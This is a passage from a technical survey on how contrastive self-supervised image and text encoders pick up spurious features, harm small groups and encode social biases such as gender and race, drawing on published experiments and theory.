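
Subtracting the second eigenvalue from the first gives 2(s − c). Gender therefore has the larger eigenvalue exactly when s exceeds c.

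Each eigenvalue measures how reliably a feature agrees across two views, as (1 − 2q)² did for a single feature. As an invented example, let r = 0.70, s = 0.18, c = 0.08 and g = 0.04. These are probabilities that add up to 1. Two views of a photograph then agree on gender 88% of the time (r + s) and on hair colour 78% of the time (r + c). The eigenvalue is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, which is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 for gender and 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 for hair colour. In a close-up, many crops leave out the hair but still show some cue to gender, which would make s larger than c.

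The link to training comes through the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to analyse. For an encoder f, a view x, its positive x⁺ and a random view x⁻, it is

$$
L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^{-})\right)^2\right]
$$

An encoder that can compute any function minimises this loss by keeping the directions with the largest eigenvalues, one per embedding dimension. One of these directions has the same value for every group, so it doesn't distinguish between them. With two dimensions, the encoder uses the other one for gender and loses hair colour. With three, it keeps both, but the groups still differ more by gender than by hair colour. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but they also have to encode far more than two features.

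### Does the argument fit real encoders?

For CelebA, *Views Can Be Deceiving* reports estimated connections of 10.4 between groups that share gender, 3.7 between groups that share hair colour and 2.8 between groups that share neither. These numbers are proxies for the weights in the matrix, so their order matters more than their size, and gender should dominate because its connection is strongest. The estimates come from linear classifiers fitted to CLIP embeddings, with groups treated as closely connected if a classifier separates them poorly. But CLIP already separates faces by gender very well, which could make the link between blond women and blond men look weaker than it would be for an untrained encoder.

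*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) raises a more basic objection. If no two photographs can produce the same view, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss and still be useless for a later task. In the four-group model, s, c and g would all be zero, every eigenvalue would equal r, and the loss would favour neither gender nor hair. It must be very rare for two large photographs to produce exactly the same view, so the graph argument needs an encoder that treats similar views as identical. How it does so depends on the network's design as well as on the augmentations.

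Some experimental evidence supports extending results about the spectral loss to InfoNCE. *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026) compared three SimCLR encoders with one trained on the spectral loss, all on CIFAR-100 images. The top 16 of 64 spectral features retained 82–84% of the full set's accuracy for SimCLR and 86% for the spectral encoder. The two losses gave similar results on small pictures of objects, but this doesn't show that either would rank gender above hair colour.

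In *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) identify early reliance on a few dominant directions as a sign that an encoder is learning spurious features. Their method encourages the embeddings to vary by similar amounts in all directions, which leaves more room for features with smaller eigenvalues. It needs no labels and improved robustness for both SimCLR and SimSiam.

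### Changing the number of images from each group

Showing an encoder equal numbers of each group, including rare ones such as blond men, may not keep it from learning too much about gender. In the four-group model, the groups are already equal in size, and gender still dominates whenever s exceeds c.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested resampling on five datasets. Downsampling discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, while upsampling repeats images from the smaller ones. The researchers mostly used SimSiam, with SimCLR as a check. SimSiam uses no negatives, so its results concern what an encoder learns from positive pairs. The spectral loss includes negatives, so it describes SimSiam only loosely.

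On CelebA, worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair was 77.5% without resampling. Upsampling raised it by 4.1 points and downsampling by 0.3, while a third scheme for balancing the groups lowered it by 1.7. On Spurious CIFAR-10, where an added cue usually indicates the class, upsampling lowered worst-group accuracy by 19.4 points. An encoder that sees the same few images repeatedly may memorise them, which could explain the drop. Downsampling has the opposite problem, because it discards data.

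*Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, an earlier workshop version of the work, fitted the final classifier on data in which the class and the spurious attribute were no longer correlated. The classifier had no reason to prefer the spurious cue, yet it still performed much worse on the weakest group than on average. This suggests that the problem lies in the embeddings, from which the classifier could not easily extract the class for every group. Balancing image-text data is a different intervention because it also changes the captions an encoder learns from.

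### Stronger alterations

Adding more standard augmentations doesn't reliably help either, judging by recent tests on networks trained with labels. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), RandAugment, which applies a random mix of image alterations, left the gap between groups on CelebA almost unchanged, at 6.80 compared with 6.76 without it. *Corner Cases* (2025) compared a network trained without augmentation with one trained with several strong augmentations, using pictures of objects divided into four groups. With augmentation, accuracy rose for three groups and fell for the fourth. The paper suggests that standard augmentations may end up highlighting spurious features because they don't take such features into account.

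An augmentation makes an unwanted cue less useful only if it alters that cue. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that methods that alter an object but keep its original background can leave spurious cues in place. In a portrait of a nurse, changing the background would alter the hospital corridor but not the nurse's face.

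### Pruning the later layers

Hamidieh and colleagues propose a remedy called late-layer transformation-based view generation (LateTVG), which alters the encoder as well as the image. In their workshop experiments, they had found that the later layers of an encoder held a disproportionate share of the spurious information, while information about the class was spread throughout the network.

At each training step, LateTVG makes two augmented views of an image as usual. One goes through the normal encoder, and the other goes through a temporary copy in which the later-layer weights closest to zero have been set to zero. Training then pulls the two embeddings together. A feature that depends on the missing weights differs between the embeddings, so the encoder learns to rely on it less, just as it learns to rely less on colour when augmentations change an image's colours. The method needs no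 labels for gender or the target class during pretraining.

On CelebA with SimSiam, LateTVG raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 83.1%, a larger gain than upsampling achieved. The method works only if the unwanted feature depends more on the later layers. In the workshop version of the paper, it lowered worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 27.7% to 20.3% or less in every reported setting. The spurious cue in MetaShift is whether a scene is indoors or outdoors. The researchers suspected that this cue was harder to learn than the class, which would violate the method's assumption.

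Spurious information can remain in a model's representations after worst-group accuracy improves. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, the workshop paper's most successful setting raised worst-group accuracy from 48.0% to 52.3%, but a linear probe could still identify the background 86.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% before. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that networks trained with labels also retained simple spurious features after learning the correct ones. If gender behaves like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, LateTVG could make hair colour easier to recognise in every group while leaving gender almost as easy to detect as before.

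## How dominant groups shape the embedding space

The four-group model had equal numbers of blond men and dark-haired women, but real photo collections are rarely so even. An anchor's negatives come from the same data as the anchor, so the size of a group determines how often training compares its members with one another.

### Few comparisons within a small group

Suppose 90% of the people in a dataset belong to a dominant group and 10% to a minority group. Two people picked at random both come from the dominant group 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both from the minority 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The remaining 18% of pairs contain one of each. With a 99/1 split, only one pair in 10,000 contains two people from the minority.

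If a minority group makes up 10% of the training data, only about 1% of anchor-negative pairs contain two of its members, so the encoder gets very little training in telling them apart. The shortage is milder for each individual, because about 10% of a minority anchor's negatives still come from its own group. In SimCLR's largest batch, which has 16,382 negatives per anchor, that is about 1,640 negatives.

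The logarithm in the loss further reduces the effect of the shortage. Once a group feature has ruled out all negatives from other groups, distinguishing an anchor from the rest of its own group can lower its loss by at most another ln(1 + pK), where K is the number of negatives and p is the group's share of the data. In the same batch, this limit is 9.60 for a dominant-group anchor and 7.40 for a minority one. But the dominant group has nine times as many anchors, so it accounts for 92% of the total reduction still possible.

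These upper limits suggest that an encoder with limited capacity will favour details that vary within the dominant group. For example, if most of the faces are young, encoding fine differences among young faces lowers the loss more than encoding those among old faces.

### One class cut to fifty pictures

In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) deliberately made one group small and measured how its embeddings moved. Their first experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each class and shows objects and animals, not people. For each class in turn, they kept only 50 of its pictures (1%), trained a SimCLR encoder on the resulting dataset, and compared it with one trained on the full, balanced set.

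They define the distance between two classes, l and m, as one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs with one picture from each. Their measure of harm divides the distance in the encoder that saw few pictures of class k by the distance in the balanced encoder:

$$
\mathrm{RH}(l, m; k) = \frac{D(l, m; f_k)}{D(l, m; f_{\mathrm{bal}})}
$$

A ratio below 1 means the two classes moved closer together. The distance between automobiles and trucks fell to 0.78 of its balanced value when the training data had few automobiles, and to 0.83 when it had few trucks. Airplanes and ships also moved closer together (0.89 and 0.94, depending on which class was small), as did deer and horses (0.85 and 0.95). Airplanes and ships often share a blue background, and deer and horses often share a green one.

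Maity and colleagues call this representation harm because it lumps a small group together with a similar large one and blurs what is distinctive about the smaller group. They also call it a collapse, but that is a strong term for a 22% reduction in distance.

The results with SimSiam were similar, at 0.83 for automobiles and 0.88 for trucks. SimSiam uses no negatives, so a shortage of negatives from the small class can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also doesn't show that contrastive training is worse than the alternatives here, because fifty pictures are very few for any method and the comparison doesn't include an encoder trained with labels.

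### Female attorneys and female paralegals

Maity and colleagues switched from images to text to get evidence about people. They trained an encoder on BiasBios, a dataset of about 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations, with gender inferred from pronouns. They used SimCSE, a text counterpart of SimCLR, which runs the same text through the network twice, randomly switching off different parts each time, and treats the two outputs as a positive pair.

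In occupations where most biographies are of men, women's biographies can be closer in the embedding space to those of women in a related occupation than to those of men in the same one. Female attorneys were closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys, with the first distance 0.94 times the second. Only 15% of the surgeons' biographies are of women, and these were closer to those of female dentists than to those of male surgeons, with a ratio of 0.95. The ratio was also 0.95 for female architects, who were closer to female interior designers than to male architects. Male nurses were likewise closer to male dentists than to female nurses, with a ratio of 0.97.

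These ratios are weaker evidence about group size than the CIFAR-10 ones, because they compare two distances within a single encoder, and no encoder trained on balanced biographies was available for comparison. Words such as "she" could bring the embeddings of female attorneys and female paralegals together even if every group were the same size. The encoder also started from BERT, a language model already trained on other text by a different method, so part of the pattern may come from that earlier training.

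The distances didn't reliably predict which mistakes a classifier would make. Maity and colleagues trained a classifier to predict occupation from the embeddings, giving men and women equal weight within each occupation. It recognised female and male surgeons about equally often, but when it was wrong, it tended to mistake the women for dentists and the men for physicians, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would have missed. Yet the closeness of female attorneys to female paralegals did not show up in the classifier's errors. The researchers suspect that the classifier relied on only some of the features, whereas the distance is calculated from all of them.

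Some of the classifier's mistakes had little to do with gender. Paralegals make up about 0.4% of the biographies and attorneys 8.3%. The classifier labelled 66% of the female paralegals and 61% of the male ones as attorneys, and correctly identified only 14% of the women and 11% of the men.

### Why a small group moves towards a similar large one

To find out whether this comes from the loss itself or from the network, Maity and colleagues left the network out of the calculation and let every item take any position on the sphere of possible embeddings. They described the data with a stochastic block model, which links items at random with probabilities that depend on their groups. An item belongs to group $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. An item from group $k$ and one from group $k'$ are treated as similar, forming a positive pair, with probability $\alpha_{kk'}$. This model resembles the augmentation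 graph, but its groups can differ in size.

Their theorem says that, as the number of items grows without limit, all items in group k end up at the same point $h_k$. These points minimise

$$
-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \pi_k \sum_{k'} w_{kk'}\, h_k\cdot h_{k'} \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k \log \sum_{k'} \pi_{k'}\, e^{h_k\cdot h_{k'}/\tau},
\qquad
w_{kk'} = \frac{\pi_{k'}\alpha_{kk'}}{\sum_j \pi_j\alpha_{kj}}
$$

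The first term pulls linked groups together. The weight $w_{kk'}$ is the share of group k's positive partners that come from group k′. The second term pushes all groups apart, and larger groups push harder.

An invented example shows how the weights change when a group shrinks. Two items from the same group are similar with probability 0.8, an item from group 1 and one from group 2 are similar with probability 0.4, and group 3 has no links to the others. If the groups are equal in size, 33% of group 1's positive partners come from group 2. If group 1 shrinks to 1% of the data and the other two groups split the rest equally, that share rises to 96%. Group 1's members are as similar to one another as before, but there are so few of them that almost all the items similar to them belong to group 2.

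Maity and colleagues simulated three such groups, again with links only between the first two. The cosine similarity between groups 1 and 2 was 0.52 when group 1 had 64 items, 0.70 when it had 16, and 0.83 when it had four. Meanwhile, the similarity between the two large groups fell from −0.87 to −1, which put them at opposite points on the sphere.

They also solved the limiting formula for different probabilities that an item from group 1 and one from group 2 are similar. At a probability of 0.4, the two groups became identical in the embedding space once group 1 fell below about 1.6% of the data. At 0.1, they didn't merge even when group 1 was very rare.

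The pull on group 1 doesn't explain this difference by itself, since 86% of group 1's positive partners in the invented example would still come from group 2 at the lower probability. But group 2 is also pulled less towards group 1. The total attraction in both directions falls by about a third, which may be enough for the second term to keep the groups apart.

The researchers connect this to their finding that, in CIFAR-10, the dog class was harmed least when it was the small class. They describe dogs as arguably unconnected to the other classes, which is a little surprising because CIFAR-10 also includes cats.

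In the model, members of a group are interchangeable, so even the largest group ends up at a single point. The theorem therefore describes distances between groups and can't establish whether minority faces become harder to tell apart.

A newer paper, *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen and Aeron, 2026), covers a wider family of contrastive losses. It proves that under extreme imbalance all the minority classes collapse into a single vector, with a threshold that depends on the loss and the number of negatives. In the block model, by contrast, a small group merges with a large one that resembles it. If either result carried over to faces, the collapse of minority classes would make different minorities harder to tell apart, while the block model's merging would make a minority harder to tell from the majority it most resembles.

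### How much of the harm comes from the encoder

A classifier built on the encoder may have unbalanced training data of its own. Maity and colleagues separated the two sources of error with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. They fitted three linear classifiers on CIFAR-10:

| Encoder's training data | Classifier's training data | What the comparison isolates |
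|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | The starting point |
| Few automobiles | Balanced | Harm that comes through the encoder |
| Few automobiles | Few automobiles | The total harm |

When the encoder and the classifier were both trained on data with few automobiles, the system mistook automobiles for trucks 79.8 percentage points more often than at the baseline. With the same encoder and a classifier trained on balanced data, the increase was 6.2 points. The encoder therefore accounts for about 8% of the original increase, and the classifier's training data accounts for the rest.

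The classifier looks especially bad in this test because it had only seven or eight automobiles to learn from. But the encoder also reduced accuracy. Across the six classes the researchers focus on, it lowered accuracy on the class with few pictures by at least 7.9 points, and by 15.5 points for deer. With SimSiam, it raised the rate at which automobiles were mistaken for trucks by 14.5 points.

Balancing the classifier's data can therefore remove much of the harm, but not all of it. It also requires group labels, which engineers may not have.

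### Frequent classes can help rare ones

Some earlier research seems to point the other way. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) trained encoders with and without labels on balanced and unbalanced versions of ImageNet that had the same number of images. They fitted a linear probe to each encoder using balanced data. In the unbalanced versions below, the rarest class had 0.4% as many images as the most common one.

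| Training method | Images | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, without labels | 116,000 | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Trained with labels | 116,000 | 54.3% | 52.9% |
| MoCo-v2, without labels | 14,000 | 30.8% | 30.5% |
| Trained with labels | 14,000 | 26.3% | 24.9% |

In both cases, imbalance hurt MoCo-v2 less than it hurt the supervised encoder, although the supervised encoder was still more accurate with 116,000 images. SimSiam was also less sensitive to imbalance than supervised training.

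Liu and colleagues suggest that features learned from frequent classes are useful for rare ones. An encoder trained with labels only needs to learn enough about the frequent classes to separate them. A contrastive encoder has to tell individual images apart, so it learns more about each one, and some of what it learns also helps with the rare classes.

They illustrated this with altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Five frequent classes had 5,000 examples each, in which the left half showed the class and the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 image. Five rare classes had ten examples each, with a blank left half and the class on the right. A classifier for the rare classes got 70.1% right using SimCLR's embeddings and 44.3% using those of a network trained with labels. SimCLR had learned from the right halves of the frequent classes' pictures, even though they were irrelevant to those classes'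 labels.

The design helps SimCLR learn the rare objects. The random right halves came from all ten original classes, so the "frequent" pictures included thousands of halves showing those objects. In real data, a minority group's features may not appear in other groups' images. An encoder could learn to recognise glasses and wrinkles mostly from dominant-group faces, because they appear in every group, but it could not use those faces to learn a hairstyle that only minority members wear.

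Maity and colleagues reconcile the two sets of findings by pointing out that the harm is smaller than in supervised learning but still present. In their mediation analysis, most of the error came from the classifier, as expected if the encoder is fairly robust. The encoder's share might barely show in an average, since a loss of 15.5 points on deer alone would lower the average over ten classes by less than two points.

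The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results concern objects and animals, but there is some evidence from data about people. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, 2024) compared how evenly self-supervised and supervised models performed across demographic groups. Self-supervised training improved fairness by up to 30% with little loss of performance, but the embeddings still differed between groups. The difference between the embeddings of a model's best-served and worst-served groups was up to 13 times greater for protected attributes with a larger performance gap. Self-supervised learning includes methods other than contrastive ones, so the improvement may not come from the contrastive loss.

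### A preference for groups of equal size

Imbalance can also affect which features an encoder learns. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) argues that several popular methods favour features that sort the data into clusters of roughly equal size. It shows that these methods are related to k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that works best when clusters are similar in size, though the proof for SimCLR needs extra assumptions.

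They tested the idea by changing which ImageNet classes appeared together in a batch, while keeping each image's overall chance of selection the same. SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 points when its batches contained images from only eight classes instead of the usual 960. A method that learns by reconstructing missing parts of images, and makes no comparisons within a batch, lost 0.1 points. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding, because limiting each batch to eight classes is far more extreme than training on a dataset in which some classes are rare.

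In a second experiment, Assran and colleagues put a handwritten digit in the corner of each picture and made some digits much more common than others. They used a variant of another method, Masked Siamese Networks, that let them set which cluster sizes training favored. The encoder discarded the digit when training favored clusters of equal size, and kept it when the favored sizes matched the digits' true frequencies.

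The InfoNCE arithmetic leads to a similar expectation, because a group marker reduces the average loss most when two groups are equal in size. Representing gender, which often splits people fairly evenly, should therefore lower the loss more than representing membership of a small ethnic group. If the encoder drops the features that distinguish a small group, its members will be harder to separate from everyone else, even though dropping them may seem good for privacy.

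### Rare features end up weaker

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, follow individual neurons during training. Their network is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with one attention layer followed by one layer of neurons. They describe each input as a mixture of a few features plus noise. Feature $j$ appears at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon_j$.

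In the first stage of training, neurons grow in the direction of the features, and noise fades. The guaranteed growth of a neuron's weight on feature j at each step is roughly a factor of

$$
1 - \eta\lambda + \eta C \varepsilon_j
$$

where η is the learning rate, λ controls how fast unused weights shrink, and C is the same for all features. Small differences compound. If ηC is 0.01 and λ is zero, 500 steps multiply the weight on a feature with ε = 1 by about 145, and the weight on one that is half as common by about 12.

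In the second stage, some neurons specialise in a single feature, while others respond to a mixture. The researchers call the first group "lucky neurons" because their random starting weights happened to favour one feature. In the third stage, the weights settle. By the theorem, a neuron's weight on each of its main features then lies in a range proportional to $\varepsilon_j/\varepsilon_{\max}$, so if a feature is a tenth as common as the most common one, its range is a tenth as high.

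Imbalance also reduces the guaranteed number of specialists. With m neurons and d features, each feature gets at least about $m\,d^{-(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\min})^2}$ specialists. With ten features, and ignoring constants, that is one neuron in ten if all features are equally common, but one in 10,000 if the rarest is half as common as the most common. At a ratio of nine to one, the exponent is 81 and the minimum is effectively zero. This minimum doesn't predict how many specialists a real network will have, but in simulations, the number of neurons aligned with a rare feature grew as the feature became more common.

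The theory is about rare features, so it applies to minority groups only to the extent that recognising their members depends on features that are rare in the data as a whole. It also assumes that features occur independently, but hairstyle, skin tone and clothing are often correlated.

### Pruning small neurons

Neurons for rare features have small weights, so Liao and colleagues propose using weight size to find them. At each training step, their method temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights, computes the loss, and then updates all the neurons, including those it switched off. Inputs that contain a rare feature have a higher loss because the neurons that detect it are off. These inputs therefore influence the update more, and the weight on the rare feature grows.

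With pruning, the range for the final weight no longer depends on how rare the feature is. The proof assumes that the method prunes only neurons for the rarest feature and that the other features have similar weights.

LateTVG has the opposite aim. It prunes the network for only one of the two views, so that the encoder relies less on what the missing weights carried. Liao and colleagues pass both views and all the negatives through the pruned network, and the encoder ends up relying more on what those weights carried. Engineers who want to help a minority group without strengthening an unwanted cue would have to test which effect is stronger on their own data.

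The researchers tested pruning on datasets of objects and animals that include both common and rare classes. The gap below is the difference in accuracy between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth.

| Training set | Largest class ÷ smallest | Accuracy without → with pruning | Gap without → with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.9% → 91.5% | 1.5 → 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.2% → 81.3% | 5.7 → 5.6 points |
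| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.1% → 54.9% | 7.1 → 4.4 points |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.2% → 65.1% | 8.5 → 7.2 points |

Pruning clearly improved accuracy on unbalanced data, but on CIFAR-10 it helped common and rare classes about equally. Higher overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a method has helped the smallest groups catch up.

### Stronger alterations for images that are hard to learn

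Boosted contrastive learning, which needs no labels, looks for rare images by their loss instead. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, so an image whose loss stays high is more likely to be rare. *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2022) keeps a running average of each image's loss and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A higher score makes extra augmentations more likely and stronger. The encoder then can't match the image's two views using only the easiest cues, which pushes it to learn more about that image.

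The method raised SimCLR's accuracy on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 from 48.7% to 50.5% for common classes and from 44.0% to 46.0% for rare ones. On an unbalanced set of photographs of places, SimCLR alone was already more accurate on rare classes than on common ones (35.6% against 31.1%), and the method improved both. So rare classes aren't always harder, and how distinctive a class looks must matter as well.

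Maity and colleagues checked whether boosted contrastive learning also keeps a small class from moving towards a similar one, and found that it partly helped. The ratio for automobiles and trucks, which would be 1 if nothing had changed from balanced training, rose from 0.78 to 0.83 when automobiles were rare and from 0.83 to 0.90 when trucks were rare. With this encoder, accuracy still fell by 5.3 points for automobiles and 3.7 points for trucks.

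Their theory suggests two more direct remedies: giving small groups more weight in the loss, and changing which items count as similar. Both require knowing which group each item belongs to, which most datasets for contrastive pretraining don't record.

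## What image-only encoders have been found to encode about people

Most of the experiments described so far used pictures of objects, animals or digits, but since 2020 researchers have also tested trained image-only encoders on photographs of people. They found that some encoders place images of men closer to images of careers and images of women closer to images of families, and that embeddings can reveal a person's race. It is harder to establish how much contrastive learning is responsible for this, because the encoders also differ in training data, size and design.

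### An association test for pictures

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In that test, people sort words or pictures into categories as quickly as they can, and psychologists take faster sorting as a sign that someone associates two categories. An encoder has no reaction time, so the new version, the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), compares cosine similarities.

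One of the tests uses 40 photographs of men (X), 40 of women (Y), 21 pictures of careers, such as offices (A), and 21 of families (B). For each photograph w of a person, it takes the average similarity to the career pictures and subtracts the average similarity to the family pictures:

$$
s_w = \frac{1}{21}\sum_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \frac{1}{21}\sum_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)
$$

The effect size d is the difference between the men's average score, $\bar{s}_X$, and the women's, $\bar{s}_Y$, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the scores over all 80 photographs:

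$$
d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}
$$

Suppose the men's photographs are 0.05 more similar to careers than to families, the women's are 0.01 less similar to careers than to families, and the standard deviation is 0.08. Then the effect size d is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so a small difference in similarity can produce a fairly large effect size if the photographs vary little. To check whether chance could explain a result, the test shuffles the photographs between the two groups many times and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one.

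Steed and Caliskan tested SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, and iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel, without positives or negatives. Both models were trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of people even though its labels mostly name objects. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the paper's loosest threshold, p < 0.10.

| Groups and attributes compared | Pictures per group | SimCLRv2 | iGPT |
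|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 35 | 1.69* | 0.34* |
| Men / women, career / family | 40 | 0.74* | 0.62* |
| Men / women, science / liberal arts | 40 | −0.10 | 0.44* |
| White / Black people, tools / weapons | 6 | 1.38* | 0.86* |
| Other people / Arab-Muslims, pleasant / unpleasant | 10 | 1.06* | 0.86* |
| European / African Americans, pleasant / unpleasant | 6 | −0.57 | −0.62 |
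| Thin / overweight people, pleasant / unpleasant | 10 | −0.30 | 1.67* |

Across all 15 tests and both encoders, 13 of the 30 results pass that threshold, compared with about three expected by chance. The career result is among the most convincing because it uses the most photographs and the researchers chose only family pictures with equal numbers of men and women. Women therefore can't be closer to "family" simply because more of them appear in those pictures. The weapons result uses only six faces per group, so it is much less robust.

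Steed and Caliskan suggest that the encoders learned these associations from the settings in which people appear. In a similar collection of web photographs, women appear more often in homes or hotels, and men in industrial or construction scenes. SimCLR could learn this through cropping. If one crop of a photograph shows a woman and the other shows the kitchen behind her, training pulls their representations together. But iGPT, which doesn't train on pairs of views, also associates men with careers, so there must be other ways to learn these associations.

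### Eleven methods, one dataset

*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) compared 11 ways of training image encoders without labels. Every encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so differences between them can't be due to architecture or training data, although batch sizes and training times varied. Some of the methods were contrastive. Others trained the network on a geometric task, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated, or grouped the images into clusters and trained the network to predict each image's cluster.

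The researchers ran 39 association tests on each encoder and counted the associations with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. In the final layer, the contrastive encoders had between 8 and 12 such associations, a clustering method called ODC had two, and the rotation encoder had none. But a geometric method that predicts the relative position of two patches had about as many as the contrastive encoders. Comparing five contrastive encoders with five others gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

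The study's "contrastive" group includes BYOL, which doesn't use negatives. BYOL trains a network to predict the embedding that a slowly changing copy of itself gives to another view of the same image. It had more associations than a network trained with labels, so the results don't show that negatives are the cause. All the methods in the group pull together the embeddings of two views of one image.

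The association test can also find "biases" in a network that has learned nothing about people, which makes any such count less reliable. Sirotkin and colleagues found many in a ResNet-50 with random weights. For 13 of them, they scrambled the pixels in the pictures of the two groups being compared, which destroys shapes but keeps brightness and colours. Eleven of the associations remained. Pleasant pictures tend to be brighter than unpleasant ones, and photographs of light-skinned people tend to be brighter than those of dark-skinned people, so a network can associate photographs of light-skinned people with pleasant pictures without representing race.

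Early layers of the trained encoders had similar problems. At the second block, four of five associations were the same in every model, and all four concerned race. The methods differed more in the later layers, where the contrastive encoders gained associations. The later associations are more likely to involve what the pictures show, though some of the difference in the number of associations could still reflect how much brightness information reaches the final layer.

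To test whether the associations affect decisions, the researchers trained classifiers on SimCLR and ODC embeddings to recognise the relationship between people in a photograph. For professional relationships, SimCLR was more accurate than ODC on pictures of only men (82.5% against 74.6%) and less accurate on those of only women (72.7% against 81.8%). That matches SimCLR's stronger association between men and careers. But the percentages for women equal eight and nine out of 11, so the test may have had as few as 11 such pictures, and the difference may be a single photograph.

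### Recovering race from an embedding

An association test measures entanglement, and an encoder can pass it even when race or gender is easy to predict from its embeddings. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, He and Zhang (2021) tested how well gender can be predicted on UTKFace, a set of more than 23,000 faces labelled with gender, age and race. They trained one ResNet-18 network with gender labels and another with SimCLR, then fitted a gender classifier to the SimCLR embeddings. That classifier was 85.8% accurate, close to the 87.5% of the network trained with gender labels.

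They then simulated an attacker who has people's embeddings but not their photographs, plus a separate set of embeddings from people whose race is known. The attacker trained a small network on the second set to predict race, which has five categories in UTKFace. The network was right 70.1% of the time with the contrastive embeddings and 42.2% with the supervised ones. Always guessing the most common category would be right 42.1% of the time, so the supervised embeddings barely helped the attacker.

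A phone app might turn a user's face into an embedding and send only the embedding to a company, which estimates the user's gender from it. Someone who steals the company's embeddings could infer the users' race, even though the users never disclosed it and their photographs never left their phones. The users would lose control over who knows their race, even if the app worked equally well for everyone. Wrong guesses could also harm people if the thief acted on them. The embeddings add much less risk if the thief already has the photographs.

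The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. The supervised network was trained only on gender labels, which did not reward keeping information about race, and a network trained on race labels would presumably encode race very well. The contrastive encoder was also trained on an extra 100,000 unlabelled images from another dataset. A fairer test of the loss would compare SimCLR with a non-contrastive method such as BYOL on the same faces.

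He and Zhang also tested another kind of privacy, whether an attacker can tell if a particular image was in the training set, and found that contrastive training protected it better. In one comparison, their attack was right 81.0% of the time for a supervised model and 62.0% for a contrastive one, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the difference to augmentation, which shows the encoder a different version of each image every time and makes it less likely to memorise the original.

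### When reading gender well counts as fairness

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, reached a more favourable conclusion about training without labels. They trained their encoder, SEER, on a billion randomly chosen Instagram images using SwAV, which assigns views of an image to learned clusters and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from another. SwAV doesn't push individual images apart, so the results apply only loosely to SimCLR.

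In one test, the researchers took a face from a video dataset whose participants had stated their own gender, then searched UTKFace for the picture with the most similar embedding. They counted the match as correct if the two people had the same gender label.

| Training method and data | Women | Men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 67.5% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 62.1% | 93.0% | 50.3% |
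| SwAV, Instagram | 86.7% | 96.1% | 78.2% |
| SwAV, Instagram, 10 billion weights | 93.9% | 95.8% | 90.3% |

The first three encoders share a network design, so comparing them helps separate the effects of training method and data. Replacing labels with SwAV widened the gap between men and women from 24 to 31 percentage points. Replacing ImageNet with Instagram narrowed it to 9, and using a much larger network narrowed it to 2. The improvement therefore came from the data and the network's size, not from the training method. There were also far more Instagram images than ImageNet images, so we can't tell from this experiment whether their variety or their number mattered more.

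SEER does well on this test because it represents gender more reliably, especially for women. He and Zhang would count this ability as a leak if gender were the protected attribute.

Goyal and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders to label images and checked which labels they gave to faces. The network pretrained with labels gave 6.0% of lighter-skinned women a non-human label, such as an animal. SwAV gave such labels to at most 0.3% of any gender and skin-tone group even when trained on ImageNet, so the training method seems to have helped here. The rate at which the largest SEER model applied the labels "face" or "people" still differed by about 30 points between women and men. The researchers link this difference to the larger number of women in the Instagram data. The model also gave men more labels from a group that includes "beard", which could account for part of the difference.

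### Smaller gaps in hospital records

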